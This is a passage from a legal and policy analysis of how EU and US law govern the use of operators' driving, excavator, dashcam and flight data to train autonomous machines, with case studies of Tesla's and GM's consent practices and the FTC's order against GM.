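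The data must also be "readily available" to the data holder. If a car processes images on board and deletes them at once, the manufacturer has nothing to hand over. Choosing not to collect data does not by itself exempt a manufacturer, because the definition includes data it could lawfully obtain through a simple operation. But the manufacturer may consider technical complexity and cost, and continuous video from several cameras is expensive to transmit. A customer may therefore get only the clips the manufacturer selected for its own purposes.

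Video is also difficult because the Act excludes "content", such as films and photographs. The Commission treats images from a vehicle's cameras as sensor data, since nobody makes them for people to enjoy, but it does not in principle expect the data holder for an ordinary digital camera to share the pictures. A cleaner's head camera is hard to classify because it works like an ordinary camera but records video meant for a machine. Classifying the video either way would not help a cleaner whose employer or data vendor owns the camera, because the owner would be the user.

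Neither Commission document binds a court. The vehicle guidance applies only to the car industry, so for other machines it serves only as an analogy.

### What the manufacturer may do

Under Article 4(13), a manufacturer, as data holder, may use readily available non-personal data only on the basis of a contract with the user. Even with a contract, it may not extract insights about the user's finances, assets or production methods that could undermine the user's position in its own market. Under Recital 25, developing new products can be a permitted purpose, so a contract can allow training autonomous software if its terms are transparent about that use. Article 4(13) also covers machines sold before the Act applied. If a manufacturer has made reasonable efforts and still cannot identify the user, the Commission thinks it may continue using the data until the user comes forward.

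How much this protects users depends on their bargaining position. A construction company ordering 200 excavators can strike out a training clause or charge for it. Someone buying a family car will probably accept the clause along with many others.

Another limit of Article 4(13) is that it covers only non-personal data, while pedal and joystick logs may be enough to identify the person at the controls. The GDPR applies to personal data instead, and the manufacturer may be able to rely on legitimate interests without anyone's agreement. The contract rule is therefore least useful for the most revealing operator records. However, if a manufacturer calls its logs anonymous to avoid the GDPR, it needs a contract with the user to use them.

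Under Article 4(14), a data holder may give non-personal product data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user. An excavator manufacturer therefore can't sell a customer's logs to a robotics company unless the customer has agreed to such sharing. The article does not mention trained models. Recital 25 allows manufacturers to agree with users on giving third parties aggregated results from which nobody can recover the original data. A trained model that does not reproduce its training recordings may be even further removed from the data that Article 4(14) protects. If so, a manufacturer with permission to train on the logs could sell the resulting model without sharing the logs themselves.

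### An excavator and its operator

Suppose a manufacturer wants to build an excavator that digs without a person in the cab. Its current machines send joystick movements, arm positions and camera images to its servers. A rental firm owns one of these machines, a building contractor rents it for a month, and the contractor's employee operates it.

ERA (2026), the European trade association for equipment rental, describes almost the same arrangement in a guide for rental companies. The manufacturer is the data holder. The rental firm and the contractor are both users, and the contractor can ask the manufacturer directly for data from its own rental period. Which data they can get is less certain than for cars. One passage of the guide excludes diagnostics because they are interpretations of raw data, but a summary table lists them as clearly in scope.

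The employee is not a user. According to the Commission's answers, a user needs a stable right in the machine, such as ownership or a lease. An employee who is handed the keys to an excavator has no such right in it, just as an airline passenger has none in the aircraft. The Commission likewise treats a manufacturing company as the user of the robots in its factory.

| | Possession | Access | Use | Power to exclude |
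|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Yes, through its servers | Already has the data | Non-personal data only by contract with the user | Limited grounds, mainly trade secrets and safety |
| Rental firm and contractor | Once they obtain a copy | Yes, on request | Yes, but not to develop a competing excavator | Can refuse the manufacturer a contract for non-personal data |
| Employee | No | Own personal data, under the GDPR | None under the Data Act | Can object under the GDPR if a company relies on legitimate interests |

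The manufacturer must therefore negotiate with the contractor but need not ask the operator who ran the machine. Recital 25 allows business users, such as the contractor, to accept compensation for giving up their right to use or share data, and these articles do not require the contractor to pass any of that compensation to the operator.

The operator has some protection if the logs are personal data. Because the contractor is asking for data about someone else, it needs a legal ground under the GDPR before the manufacturer may hand over identifiable records. This limits what the contractor can receive but gives the operator no say in how a manufacturer uses anonymous logs. A self-employed operator who leases the same excavator has all of a user's rights and can therefore bargain over the data, even though the digging and the joystick data may be identical.

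### Competing products and Tesla's wider terms

The Data Act also restricts users. Article 4(10) forbids them from using requested data to develop a connected product that competes with the one the data came from, or from sharing the data for that purpose. Article 6 applies the same limit to companies that receive data at a user's request. The contractor could not request the excavator's logs and pass them to a firm designing a rival excavator.

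The Act allows competing services. The Commission explains that a wider ban could discourage innovation, and that the Act is meant to let independent companies compete with manufacturers' own services. A firm could use the logs to predict when the excavator will need repairs, even if the manufacturer sells such predictions too. The ban is harder to apply to driving software. A developer building its own driverless car competes with the car maker's product. But the Act defines related services to include software that adds functions to an existing product, so a developer of self-driving software for other companies' cars could argue that the ban does not apply.

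Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* restricts companies that receive data at a customer's request more than the Data Act does. They may not use the data to "develop or improve products or services that compete with Tesla's offerings". This covers services as well as products, and everything Tesla offers rather than only the kind of product that generated the data. An independent garage, for example, could not use a customer's data to improve a repair service that competes with Tesla's service centres, although the Act permits this. Tesla also forbids benchmarking, which the Act does not ban as such.

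Other Tesla terms are closer to the statute. Much like Article 6, they require recipients to use the data only for the purpose agreed with the customer and to erase it when it is no longer needed. Tesla also prohibits making models from the data "outside the agreed scope", which suggests that a customer may authorise training as long as the result does not compete with Tesla.

The broader ban may not survive a challenge in the EU. Under Article 7(2), contract terms that reduce a user's rights under these articles do not bind the user. Tesla could argue that this does not protect the garage, which is not the user. But the customer's right to share data with a garage is worth little if the garage is not allowed to use the data to offer a better repair. Tesla also reserves the right to cut off recipients who break its terms. Under the Act, a data holder that withholds data to protect trade secrets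 must give written reasons and notify the enforcing authority.

### The pending reform

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would also change the GDPR. For operator data, the main change to the Data Act concerns trade secrets. At present, a manufacturer may refuse a request outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite confidentiality measures. A compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would drop the requirement of exceptional circumstances and replace "highly likely" with "likely", according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The text would also allow refusal where there is a high risk of secrets leaking to companies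 in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection.

A contractor who wanted to send joystick logs to a developer with a parent company outside the EU could therefore be refused more often. The European Parliament may resist this. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that a draft opinion for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee would delete the new grounds for refusal.

The rules on the manufacturer's own use would stay as they are. According to Greenberg Traurig, the compromise text keeps both the requirement for the user's permission in Article 4(13) and the limit on sharing in Article 4(14). The firm lists no change to the ban on competing products. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) records that in June the Council's presidency also declined a set of late German proposals, many of which it thought would reopen the substance of the Act.

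The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which negotiations between the institutions can begin. The existing articles apply until those negotiations finish.

### Property and secrecy in the United States

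American federal law treats only a very small part of vehicle data as property. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. The recorder stores readings such as speed and braking from the moments around a crash. Anyone else generally needs consent or a court order to retrieve them, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research.

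The federal definition of an event data recorder excludes audio and video. The original technical standard required five seconds of readings from before a crash, and in December 2024 regulators decided to extend this to 20 seconds. The camera clips and long driving logs that manufacturers collect for fleet learning are therefore outside the Act. Like the EU's Data Act, the Act ties rights to the vehicle, so a courier who crashes an employer's van does not own the record of the crash.

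Rights to most other operator data start with contracts. A manufacturer obtains permission through its purchase or service terms, and an employer can claim workplace recordings in the employment contract. Trade secret law then helps whoever has the recordings to exclude others. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A manufacturer can sue an engineer who leaves with its driving archive, but it can't stop a rival from collecting its own driving data on the same streets.

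Secrecy protections do not give the customer or the driver a right to a copy of the data. Some state laws provide limited access. California's privacy law lets residents, including employees, request their personal information from larger businesses, and Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that gives vehicle owners access to data needed for repairs. No general federal law matches the Data Act's right to obtain a machine's data and send it to another company.

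### Should the operator own the record?

Neither legal system makes the employee at the controls an owner. Kate Shen, interviewed by Robotics & Automation News, argues that companies should obtain workers' explicit consent and pay them when their actions train robots. Shen co-founded Anaxi Labs, which supplies robot training data, and so has a commercial interest in how this market develops. The interview is partly about data ownership, but Shen's answers concentrate on consent and pay, and do not specify what a worker could do as an owner. A full argument for ownership would need something like these premises:

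1. A record's value for training comes largely from the operator's skill.
2. People have a claim to what their skill makes valuable, unless they have sold it.
3. An ordinary wage does not buy that skill for the purpose of training a machine.
4. Ownership is the right way to recognise the claim.

The premise about skill fits behavioural cloning, in which the policy learns to reproduce what the operator did. Shen describes the knowledge in workers' actions as tacit, meaning that people can demonstrate it more easily than write it down. But others also contribute to the record's value. Pei reports a comparison showing that video of human work can be nearly useless to a robot until engineers process it. The engineers can claim credit for the improvement, but the operator can reply that they would have had nothing to process without the video.

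Suppose a policy is worth €100 and requires both the recordings and the engineering. If either is missing, the policy is worth nothing, so each side can reasonably say that its contribution is worth €100. Together they claim €200, twice what there is to share. They can agree on a division, but no measurement can show which division is correct.

Shen considers it practical to price a dataset by estimating how much it improves a model. The price of one person's data depends heavily on how that improvement is estimated. If 1,000 people record themselves folding shirts, removing one person's recordings will hardly affect the model. Comparing the model with and without that person's recordings would therefore put almost no value on each person's contribution, even though the model could not exist without the group.

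The premise about wages is the most contested. A carpenter's employer normally owns the tables the carpenter makes, although they embody the carpenter's skill. An excavator operator can answer that joystick logs, unlike tables, can be used to train a replacement for the worker who produced them. The operator was paid to dig a trench, and neither side may have considered this use of the logs when they agreed on the wage. This is a good answer for people whose records are a by-product of other work, but a much weaker one for a teleoperator who is paid to record demonstrations.

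Even if operators have a claim to the recordings, ownership may serve them badly because owners can sell. An employer could use the employment contract to require the transfer of all recordings, and an applicant who needs the job and can easily be replaced would sign it. By contrast, an employee cannot sign away the GDPR's rights to obtain a copy of personal data and to object to some uses. Supporters of ownership could make it non-transferable, or let a union exercise it for the whole workforce. Those changes would address the imbalance, but the result would resemble labour law more than property. The argument supports rights that operators cannot sell, and collective bargaining over new uses, better than it supports individual ownership.

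Ownership could also divide control among too many people. A developer might need the consent of a driver, the car's owner, the manufacturer and two recognisable pedestrians to use a clip of a street. If each agreed 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the developer could use 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of such clips. With ten people the share would fall to 35 per cent. Lawyers call this an anticommons, a resource that goes to waste because too many people can block its use. This is a strong objection to ownership for traffic scenes but a weak one for a collection hall where each recording involves one operator, because a developer can leave out the recordings of anyone who refuses and train on the rest.

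## When records kept for one purpose are used to train autonomy

EU law also limits how companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose, which can stop a company from training on recordings it holds lawfully. Much operator data predates any plan to automate the work. Delivery firms keep dashcam clips to settle accident claims, and airlines keep flight data to find dangerous habits. Companies can also sell such data to buyers the people recorded never expected, as General Motors did when it sold its customers' driving data to brokers.

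### Purpose limitation

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. The stated purpose has to be fairly precise, and "training AI" would hardly be enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, advises in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities should expect a developer to describe the type of model, what it is meant to do and other known context, such as any plan to sell it.

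The rule forbids incompatible uses, not every new use. Article 6(4) tells controllers how to distinguish them. A controller can avoid the test by obtaining the person's consent to the new use, or by relying on a law that permits it for an important public aim. Otherwise it must consider at least five factors, which recital 50 lists in the text that DATUREX reproduces:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
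2. the context of collection, especially what people could reasonably expect;
3. the nature of the data;
4. the consequences of the new use for the people concerned;
5. the safeguards.

The article does not weight its factors, so good safeguards may make up for a weak link between the original and new purposes. The test is stricter if the controller originally relied on consent. Because people consent to particular purposes, guidelines from PANELFIT, a European research project, then treat any further purpose as incompatible unless the person approved it. The rules are more lenient for scientific research, which the GDPR does not treat as incompatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. A university studying driver behaviour could rely on this more easily than a company developing a commercial van.

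Lawyers disagree about whether passing the test removes the need for a new legal ground. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* describes the test as a check on compatibility, not a legal ground for processing. Yet recital 50 states that a compatible use needs no legal ground beyond the original one. The disagreement matters little when a company sells data, since the buyer becomes a controller and needs its own legal ground.

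### A delivery firm's dashcam clips

Suppose a delivery firm has 200 vans, each with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. The system saves a 20-second clip whenever a driver brakes hard, which happens about five times per van per day. Over 250 working days, the firm accumulates 250,000 clips, or roughly 1,400 hours of driving. In a notice, the firm tells staff that it uses the clips for accident claims and safety coaching. Two years later, it offers the clips, with the matching speed, steering and brake signals, to a developer of self-driving vans.

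The link between the two purposes is weak. An accident investigator wants to know what happened to one van, while the developer wants to build a product that can replace the firm's drivers. The firm can argue that both purposes concern road safety, but that description would cover almost any use of road video.

The context also counts against the sale. Drivers could not easily refuse the cameras, and the firm told them only about claims and coaching. An Irish court considered a related case under the GDPR's predecessor, which had substantively the same purpose rule. An employer had installed CCTV for security and then used the footage in disciplinary proceedings. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* explains that the court treated this as further processing for a different purpose. The employee eventually won. If disciplining staff is a different purpose from security, selling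 footage of them to another company is surely a different purpose from settling accident claims. The Irish court had no earlier judgment on the issue, so the delivery firm would find few precedents.

The problem is worse because the clips show where drivers were and when, and those selected for hard braking capture some of their worst moments. A few may show injured people, and health data has stricter protection. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. It is less clear how much a glimpse of an ambulance in street footage should count.

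The consequences differ for pedestrians and drivers. A pedestrian usually has little to fear from the training itself, because training the policy does not require identifying them. A driver could suffer if the buyer or a future employer used the clips to judge their driving. The drivers as a group may also lose their jobs to the trained vans, even though no single driver's clips would make much difference to the training. It is uncertain how much this collective harm counts under Article 6(4).

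As safeguards, the firm could delete the driver-facing video, blur faces, remove vehicle numbers and forbid the buyer to identify anyone. It would have to keep the steering and brake signals, which could still be used to identify a driver.

The sale would probably fail the test for the drivers. The firm could ask them for consent, but this would not cover the pedestrians. The firm would have to argue that blurring and the slight consequences for pedestrians make the new use compatible. Other uses of the same clips would be easier to defend.

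| Later use | Link with claims and coaching | Could drivers expect it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the firm's drivers about a dangerous junction | Close | Yes | Compatible |
| Improving the cameras' own collision alarm | Moderate | Perhaps, if the firm had explained how the system learns | Depends on the safeguards |
| Training another company's self-driving vans | Weak | No | Probably incompatible without the drivers' consent |

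### Legitimate interests in three steps

For future recordings, the firm can announce before filming that the footage will train driving software, so that training is one of the original purposes, and rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. This does not apply to footage already in the archive. The EDPB's opinion explains how to assess legitimate interests for AI models but does not analyze whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, so a developer cannot cite it as approval for reusing old clips.

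The controller first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot and detecting fraud. Developing a planned delivery van should also qualify, but keeping footage in case someone finds a use for it would not.

The controller must then show that it needs the personal data. The processing has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. If a model that involves no personal data would work as well, the processing is unnecessary. The developer can reply that simulated pedestrians do not yet behave like real ones. That supports keeping clips of unusual events, but not everything the cameras record. If the 200 vans each drive eight hours a day, continuous recording would produce 400,000 hours a year, nearly 300 times as much as the clips. The developer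 would also struggle to justify using video of the driver's face to train a driving policy.

Finally, the controller must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people recorded. The EDPB considers the kind of data, the scale, the relationship between the parties and the possible consequences. It warns that using location data can have a serious impact. People's reasonable expectations matter a great deal, and a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create one. In a case about Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify extensive processing that users could not reasonably expect, particularly if those users were children.

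A controller that would otherwise fail this balancing test can add protections, but they count only if the law does not already require them. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collection and training, deleting data on request even where the GDPR does not require it, and offering an unconditional opt-out. This goes further than the ordinary right to object, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

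At the delivery firm, a two-month pause and a simple form would give drivers a real chance to keep their clips out of the training set, though some may be afraid to submit the form if their manager processes it. Neither measure helps people in the street. To protect them, the firm would have to rely on blurring the footage and storing it only briefly.

### A reform that is not yet law

The Digital Omnibus, the package that would amend the Data Act, would also add a provision on AI to the GDPR. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would let companies use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, under a new Article 88c, and would narrow the definition of personal data. In its position of 21 October 2026, the Council kept the AI article, now numbered 88bis, and rejected the new definition. These amendments are not law yet. A separate part of the package, which postponed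 deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has applied since July.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to operate an AI system. Many already do so for training, but the legal position is disputed, and the provision would settle it. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. Safeguards and a right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only as an incidental leftover. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

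A new Article 25a would write much of the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on pseudonymous data into the GDPR. If a recipient who could not identify anyone in the data passed it to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb calls the Council's decision a "digital expropriation" and argues that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, even for data that people entered decades ago. If Cornelißen is right that the balancing exercise remains, "automatically" is too strong, though much would depend on how strictly authorities and courts applied that exercise. noyb also contends that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. This is largely true of training under legitimate interests, where people can already object, but less convincing for processing based on a contract, which the present right to object does not cover.

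Trade unions have also campaigned against the article. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject a leaked draft because it would open students' and educators' data to AI training. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that campaign groups call the article a blanket permission.

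Supporters of the Digital Omnibus emphasise cost and competitiveness. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister whose government led the Council's negotiations, predicted that the package will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Supporters can also point to legal uncertainty. When the Irish data protection authority asked for the EDPB's opinion in 2024, it noted that national authorities had no common position on AI models. A van developer working in ten countries has good reason to want those authorities to agree. Some businesses think the Council did too little. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the Council retreated from simplifying the GDPR.

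The vote is a poor guide to opinion on AI training. noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. The German objections reported there and by Cornelißen concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany may have opposed the package without opposing the AI article.

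Parliament's position is due in February 2027, but in early October its political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero. Any line of Article 88bis may change in the negotiations that follow. Cornelißen describes the article as supplying a legal ground for training. Even if it became law unchanged, that ground would not by itself make the delivery firm's sale of its archive compatible with the original purpose of settling accident claims.

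### How airlines monitor their pilots' flights

Airlines have long held detailed records of how their pilots handle aircraft, and in the United States they reached an agreement with pilots and the regulator about using them. Suppose crews keep descending too fast towards one airport. Software flags every approach that exceeds a set limit, and an analyst examines the flight without seeing the pilots' names. If the data does not explain the descent, a gatekeeper, usually a pilot from the union, contacts the crew. The gatekeeper is one of the few people who can link a flight to its crew. The pilots may explain that air traffic controllers keep them too high for too long. The gatekeeper passes this on without naming the pilots, and the airline can ask for a different approach route.

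The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) protects such programmes through a rule, 14 CFR 13.401. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which sets out and explains the rule, records that airlines and pilot associations supported monitoring but would not continue it without legal protection. To qualify, an airline must submit a plan to the FAA explaining what data it will collect, how it will analyse it and how it will correct any dangers it finds. The airline must also report its corrections and supply aggregate data, such as the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet for each aircraft type and airport.

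In return, the FAA may not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. It can still act on evidence from other sources, and it can send inspectors where the aggregate data suggests a problem. If an airline ignores a danger, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection for data collected afterwards.

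The main dispute was over how far this protection should extend. The FAA's July 2000 draft ruled out using the data for punitive enforcement but still allowed it for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected that this exception "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness" of any monitoring programme. The FAA removed the exception, which also brought the rule into line with instructions from Congress.

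The rule restricts only the FAA. It does not mention discipline by the airline or the sale of flight data to another company. The gatekeeper role comes from FAA guidance and from agreements between airlines and unions, and those agreements also limit how managers can use the data.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets broader principles. Its standards require airlines with larger aeroplanes to analyse flight data and protect the people it comes from. Under Annex 19 to the convention that created ICAO, states must prevent anyone from using protected safety data against staff in disciplinary or court proceedings, disclosing it to the public, or using it for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety. Exceptions apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime. An authority may also release data when justice or safety requires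 it, if the benefit outweighs the harm to future data collection. These principles bind states, so how far they protect a particular pilot depends on national law.

### Would training an autopilot fit the bargain?

Engineers program conventional autopilots, but an aircraft maker might want to train one on flight data instead, so that it learns to land as experienced crews do. The FAA's rule would not stop an airline from supplying the data. ICAO's principles are more restrictive because they limit protected data to safety purposes.

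The manufacturer could argue that the software would prevent accidents when crews are tired or ill. This is a good argument for software that lands the aeroplane after a pilot collapses, but a weaker one for software that lets an airline fly with one pilot instead of two, since much of the benefit would be a smaller wage bill. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the airline would still want the software if it made flying no safer. If so, safety is not its only purpose, and pilots could fairly object to the use of their safety records.

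The agreement also depends on keeping detailed records inside the airline. The FAA can monitor safety with averages, but behavioural cloning needs the instrument readings and control inputs from each moment of individual flights. Outside developers would therefore need the data that the airline does not routinely send to the regulator. Even then, they would lack the pilots' view through the windscreen, which flight data does not record.

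Pilots negotiated protection against punishment, and nothing in the FAA's account suggests that anyone raised the possibility of using the data to train their replacements. An airline that sold the data anyway might break no rule in the United States, but its pilots could become less willing to explain their mistakes to the gatekeeper. The airline would then lose safety information that flight recorders don't capture. The existing agreement could cover training software to assist or rescue a crew, if the union agreed that it did, but training software to reduce the crew would require a new agreement.

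### What other operators could borrow

The most useful part of the airline system is that it keeps names separate from records. A delivery firm could let a person chosen by the drivers hold the list that links clips to people. The coaching team could then see a dangerous manoeuvre and ask for an explanation without learning who was driving. A written list of permitted uses that managers could not extend on their own would also work in a depot or a factory.

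Other parts depend on conditions that are rare outside aviation. In 2001, airlines and pilots wanted the same thing from the FAA, and their threat to withdraw was credible because the programmes were voluntary and the FAA wanted to expand them. A delivery driver is more likely to fear the employer than a regulator, and a rule like 13.401 would not restrain the employer. Many drivers work for subcontractors and have no union to choose a gatekeeper or negotiate for them.

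Removing names also protects people less in other kinds of work. Dashcam clips, unlike flight data, can show pedestrians, and a gatekeeper could represent the drivers but not the pedestrians.

A gatekeeper could still solve the problem with the opt-out form. Drivers who did not want their clips used for training would tell the gatekeeper, who would remove those clips before the sale. The manager would see a smaller archive but not the names of the drivers who had refused.

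## Consent from drivers whose cars collect the data

Private motorists have no union to pass on a refusal, but many can refuse through the car's touchscreen or an online account. Tesla and General Motors (GM) both ask customers for permission before their cars send the company ordinary video of the road. Both companies also collect some data regardless of the answer, and the person who answers may not be the driver.

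### How cars choose what to send

A car's cameras produce far more video than a manufacturer could afford to transmit, so software in the car saves short clips and discards the rest. Engineers call the conditions for saving a clip "triggers." A trigger may fire when the driver brakes hard, when the driver takes over from the driving software, or when two sensors measure different distances to the car ahead.

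Suppose the software mistakes bicycles on a rear rack for cyclists. Engineers write a trigger for scenes like this and send it to the fleet. Cars that detect such a scene save a few seconds of video and upload them later. People or larger models label the clips, marking each bicycle as part of the car that carries it, and the engineers retrain the software on the labeled clips. They can run the new version in customers' cars, where it makes predictions without controlling anything, and collect more clips wherever it still makes mistakes.

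Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described this process in a conference talk in 2021. For one project, Tesla had written 221 triggers and repeated the cycle seven times. This produced a million clips of about ten seconds each, or some 2,800 hours of driving, with six billion labelled objects. Software did much of the labelling after the clips were recorded, so if a lorry hid a car for two seconds, it could use later frames to work out where the car had gone.

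Those labels described the scene, but Tesla's newer software also learns how to drive. In the release notes for version 12, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. A driver's steering and braking on an ordinary commute can then serve as labels that demonstrate how to drive.

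### What Tesla's customers agree to

Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, updated in February 2026, describes two kinds of camera recording that can leave a customer's car. One kind is the fleet-learning clip, which comes from the external cameras and lasts up to 30 seconds. Tesla receives these clips only if someone has consented through the "Data Sharing" menu on the touchscreen, and the customer can change that setting at any time. Tesla states that it does not link the clips to the customer or the vehicle.

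Safety-event clips are also up to 30 seconds long, but the car captures them automatically after a serious event such as a collision or an airbag deployment. Tesla links them to the vehicle identification number (VIN), and they may include the time and place. According to the notice, Tesla uses them for emergency help, vehicle evaluation and roadside assistance.

A table in the same notice lists the legal grounds for each type of data, and the entry for camera data does not mention consent. For what Tesla calls "AI data", it relies on its contract with the customer to provide services, and on legitimate interests to "improve vehicle capabilities over time". Tesla does not explain how this fits with its promise to ask before taking fleet-learning clips.

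The two statements may concern different data. Legitimate interests could cover safety-event clips that engineers later use to improve the software, or measurements that the car derives from its cameras without sending any video. The statements could also concern different steps in handling the same data. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent to retrieve information stored on someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary to provide a service the person requested. The EDPB's guidelines on connected vehicles treat a car as such a device. On this reading, Tesla would need consent to fetch a clip, but could try to rely on legitimate interests for what it does with the clip afterwards.

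If consent also covers the training, Tesla has to stop using any identifiable clips it already holds when a customer switches the setting off. If legitimate interests cover it, Tesla can continue unless the customer successfully objects. The EDPB has advised controllers not to switch to another ground once someone withdraws consent, which favours the customer. But Tesla says the clips are anonymous, and if they are, data protection law gives the customer no claim to them.

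The notice also describes the purpose of fleet learning narrowly. Tesla tells customers that the clips teach cars to recognise "things like lane lines, street signs and traffic light positions", and adds that more fleet learning will improve self-driving. A customer could understand this without realising that the software may also learn from how they took a bend. Tesla also does not publish the triggers, so a customer who agrees cannot tell which clips the car will send.

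Tesla owners can stop sharing clips for fleet learning without penalty, but Tesla warns that a car may suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability" if its owner opts out of all vehicle data collection.

Tesla gives passengers in its driverless taxis no such choice about the external cameras. Its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* describes the same kind of fleet-learning clip but includes no step at which the rider agrees to it. The rider is not driving, so the clips reveal nothing about the rider's driving skill, but they can show where someone was picked up. During the invitation-only early access period, Tesla also collects cabin camera and sound data by default.

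### What General Motors collects

General Motors states in its *U.S. Consumer Privacy Statement* (17 June 2026) that it collects video from external cameras only with consent or when the car detects a safety event. Customers can change their consent choice online and may be able to pause collection from the car.

| | Tesla | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road video | With consent, in clips of up to 30 seconds | With consent, from 2025 and newer models |
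| Video without consent | After a serious event such as a collision or airbag deployment | After a safety event such as a collision or automatic emergency braking |
| Link to the customer | None for fleet-learning clips, according to Tesla | GM lists external video as personal information |
| Cabin cameras | Off by default, with a separate choice about sharing | No images, but GM may collect findings such as drowsiness |

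GM is more candid than Tesla because it classes the video as personal information. It also discloses a gap in the consent rule. GM may collect road information such as signs and lane markings from the cameras "even when images and video are not collected", so a driver who refuses to share video can still help GM map the road.

The statement lists developing autonomous products among GM's general uses of personal information. For driving behaviour, precise location and external video, it uses the broader phrase "internal research or product development". GM keeps records of events such as hard braking for up to six months and precise location for up to three years. Its detailed retention schedule gives no retention period for video.

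In 2025, GM had more than half a million vehicles on the road with Super Cruise, which steers on mapped roads while the driver watches but does not hold the wheel. That October, GM announced a system for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. GM said the system's foundation was 700 million miles of customers' Super Cruise driving and technology from Cruise, its former robotaxi business. Because that figure counts miles driven rather than miles uploaded, it supports GM's claim to experience but does not show how much customer data has gone into training.

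### The cases over GM's data sales

GM's present terms follow a scandal over its sale of drivers' data to the insurance industry. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that insurers had raised some drivers' premiums after obtaining records from GM's connected-car service, OnStar. GM stopped the sales, and federal and state authorities opened investigations.

The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process for OnStar and for Smart Driver, a feature that gave drivers feedback on their habits. The agency said GM then sold precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the settlement order became final on 14 January 2026.

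The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from giving covered driver data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile information about people for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, GM must also get consent before it collects, uses or discloses such data, with some exceptions. It had 180 days, until mid-July 2026, to put this into practice.

The order requires GM to seek consent with a notice, separate from its privacy policy, that explains what data it collects, why, and who receives it. GM must ask again for each unrelated service, and it may not make the car work worse to penalize a driver for refusing. It must also keep records of which notice each person saw and when they agreed. Drivers can request a copy of their data or ask GM to delete it.

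Drivers received no money under the order. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) explained that a Supreme Court decision prevented it from seeking any. One commenter thought it unfair that companies pay nothing for the data they collect and sell. The agency answered that drivers could opt out of most collection, though opting out does not let them bargain with the companies.

The states did obtain money. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on 8 May, alleged that GM had sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, between 2020 and 2024. GM made about $20 million from these sales nationwide. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations, but LexisNexis received the location where each driver switched off the ignition. LexisNexis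 did not use locations in its driver ratings.

The complaint relied partly on California's version of purpose limitation. Drivers had let GM collect the data to get services such as directions and crash assistance, so selling it to help insurers rate them was a different purpose. The lawsuit was also the first to enforce the state's data minimisation rule, which limits companies to the data they reasonably need. Prosecutors alleged that GM had broken this rule by keeping driving records for years after OnStar stopped needing them.

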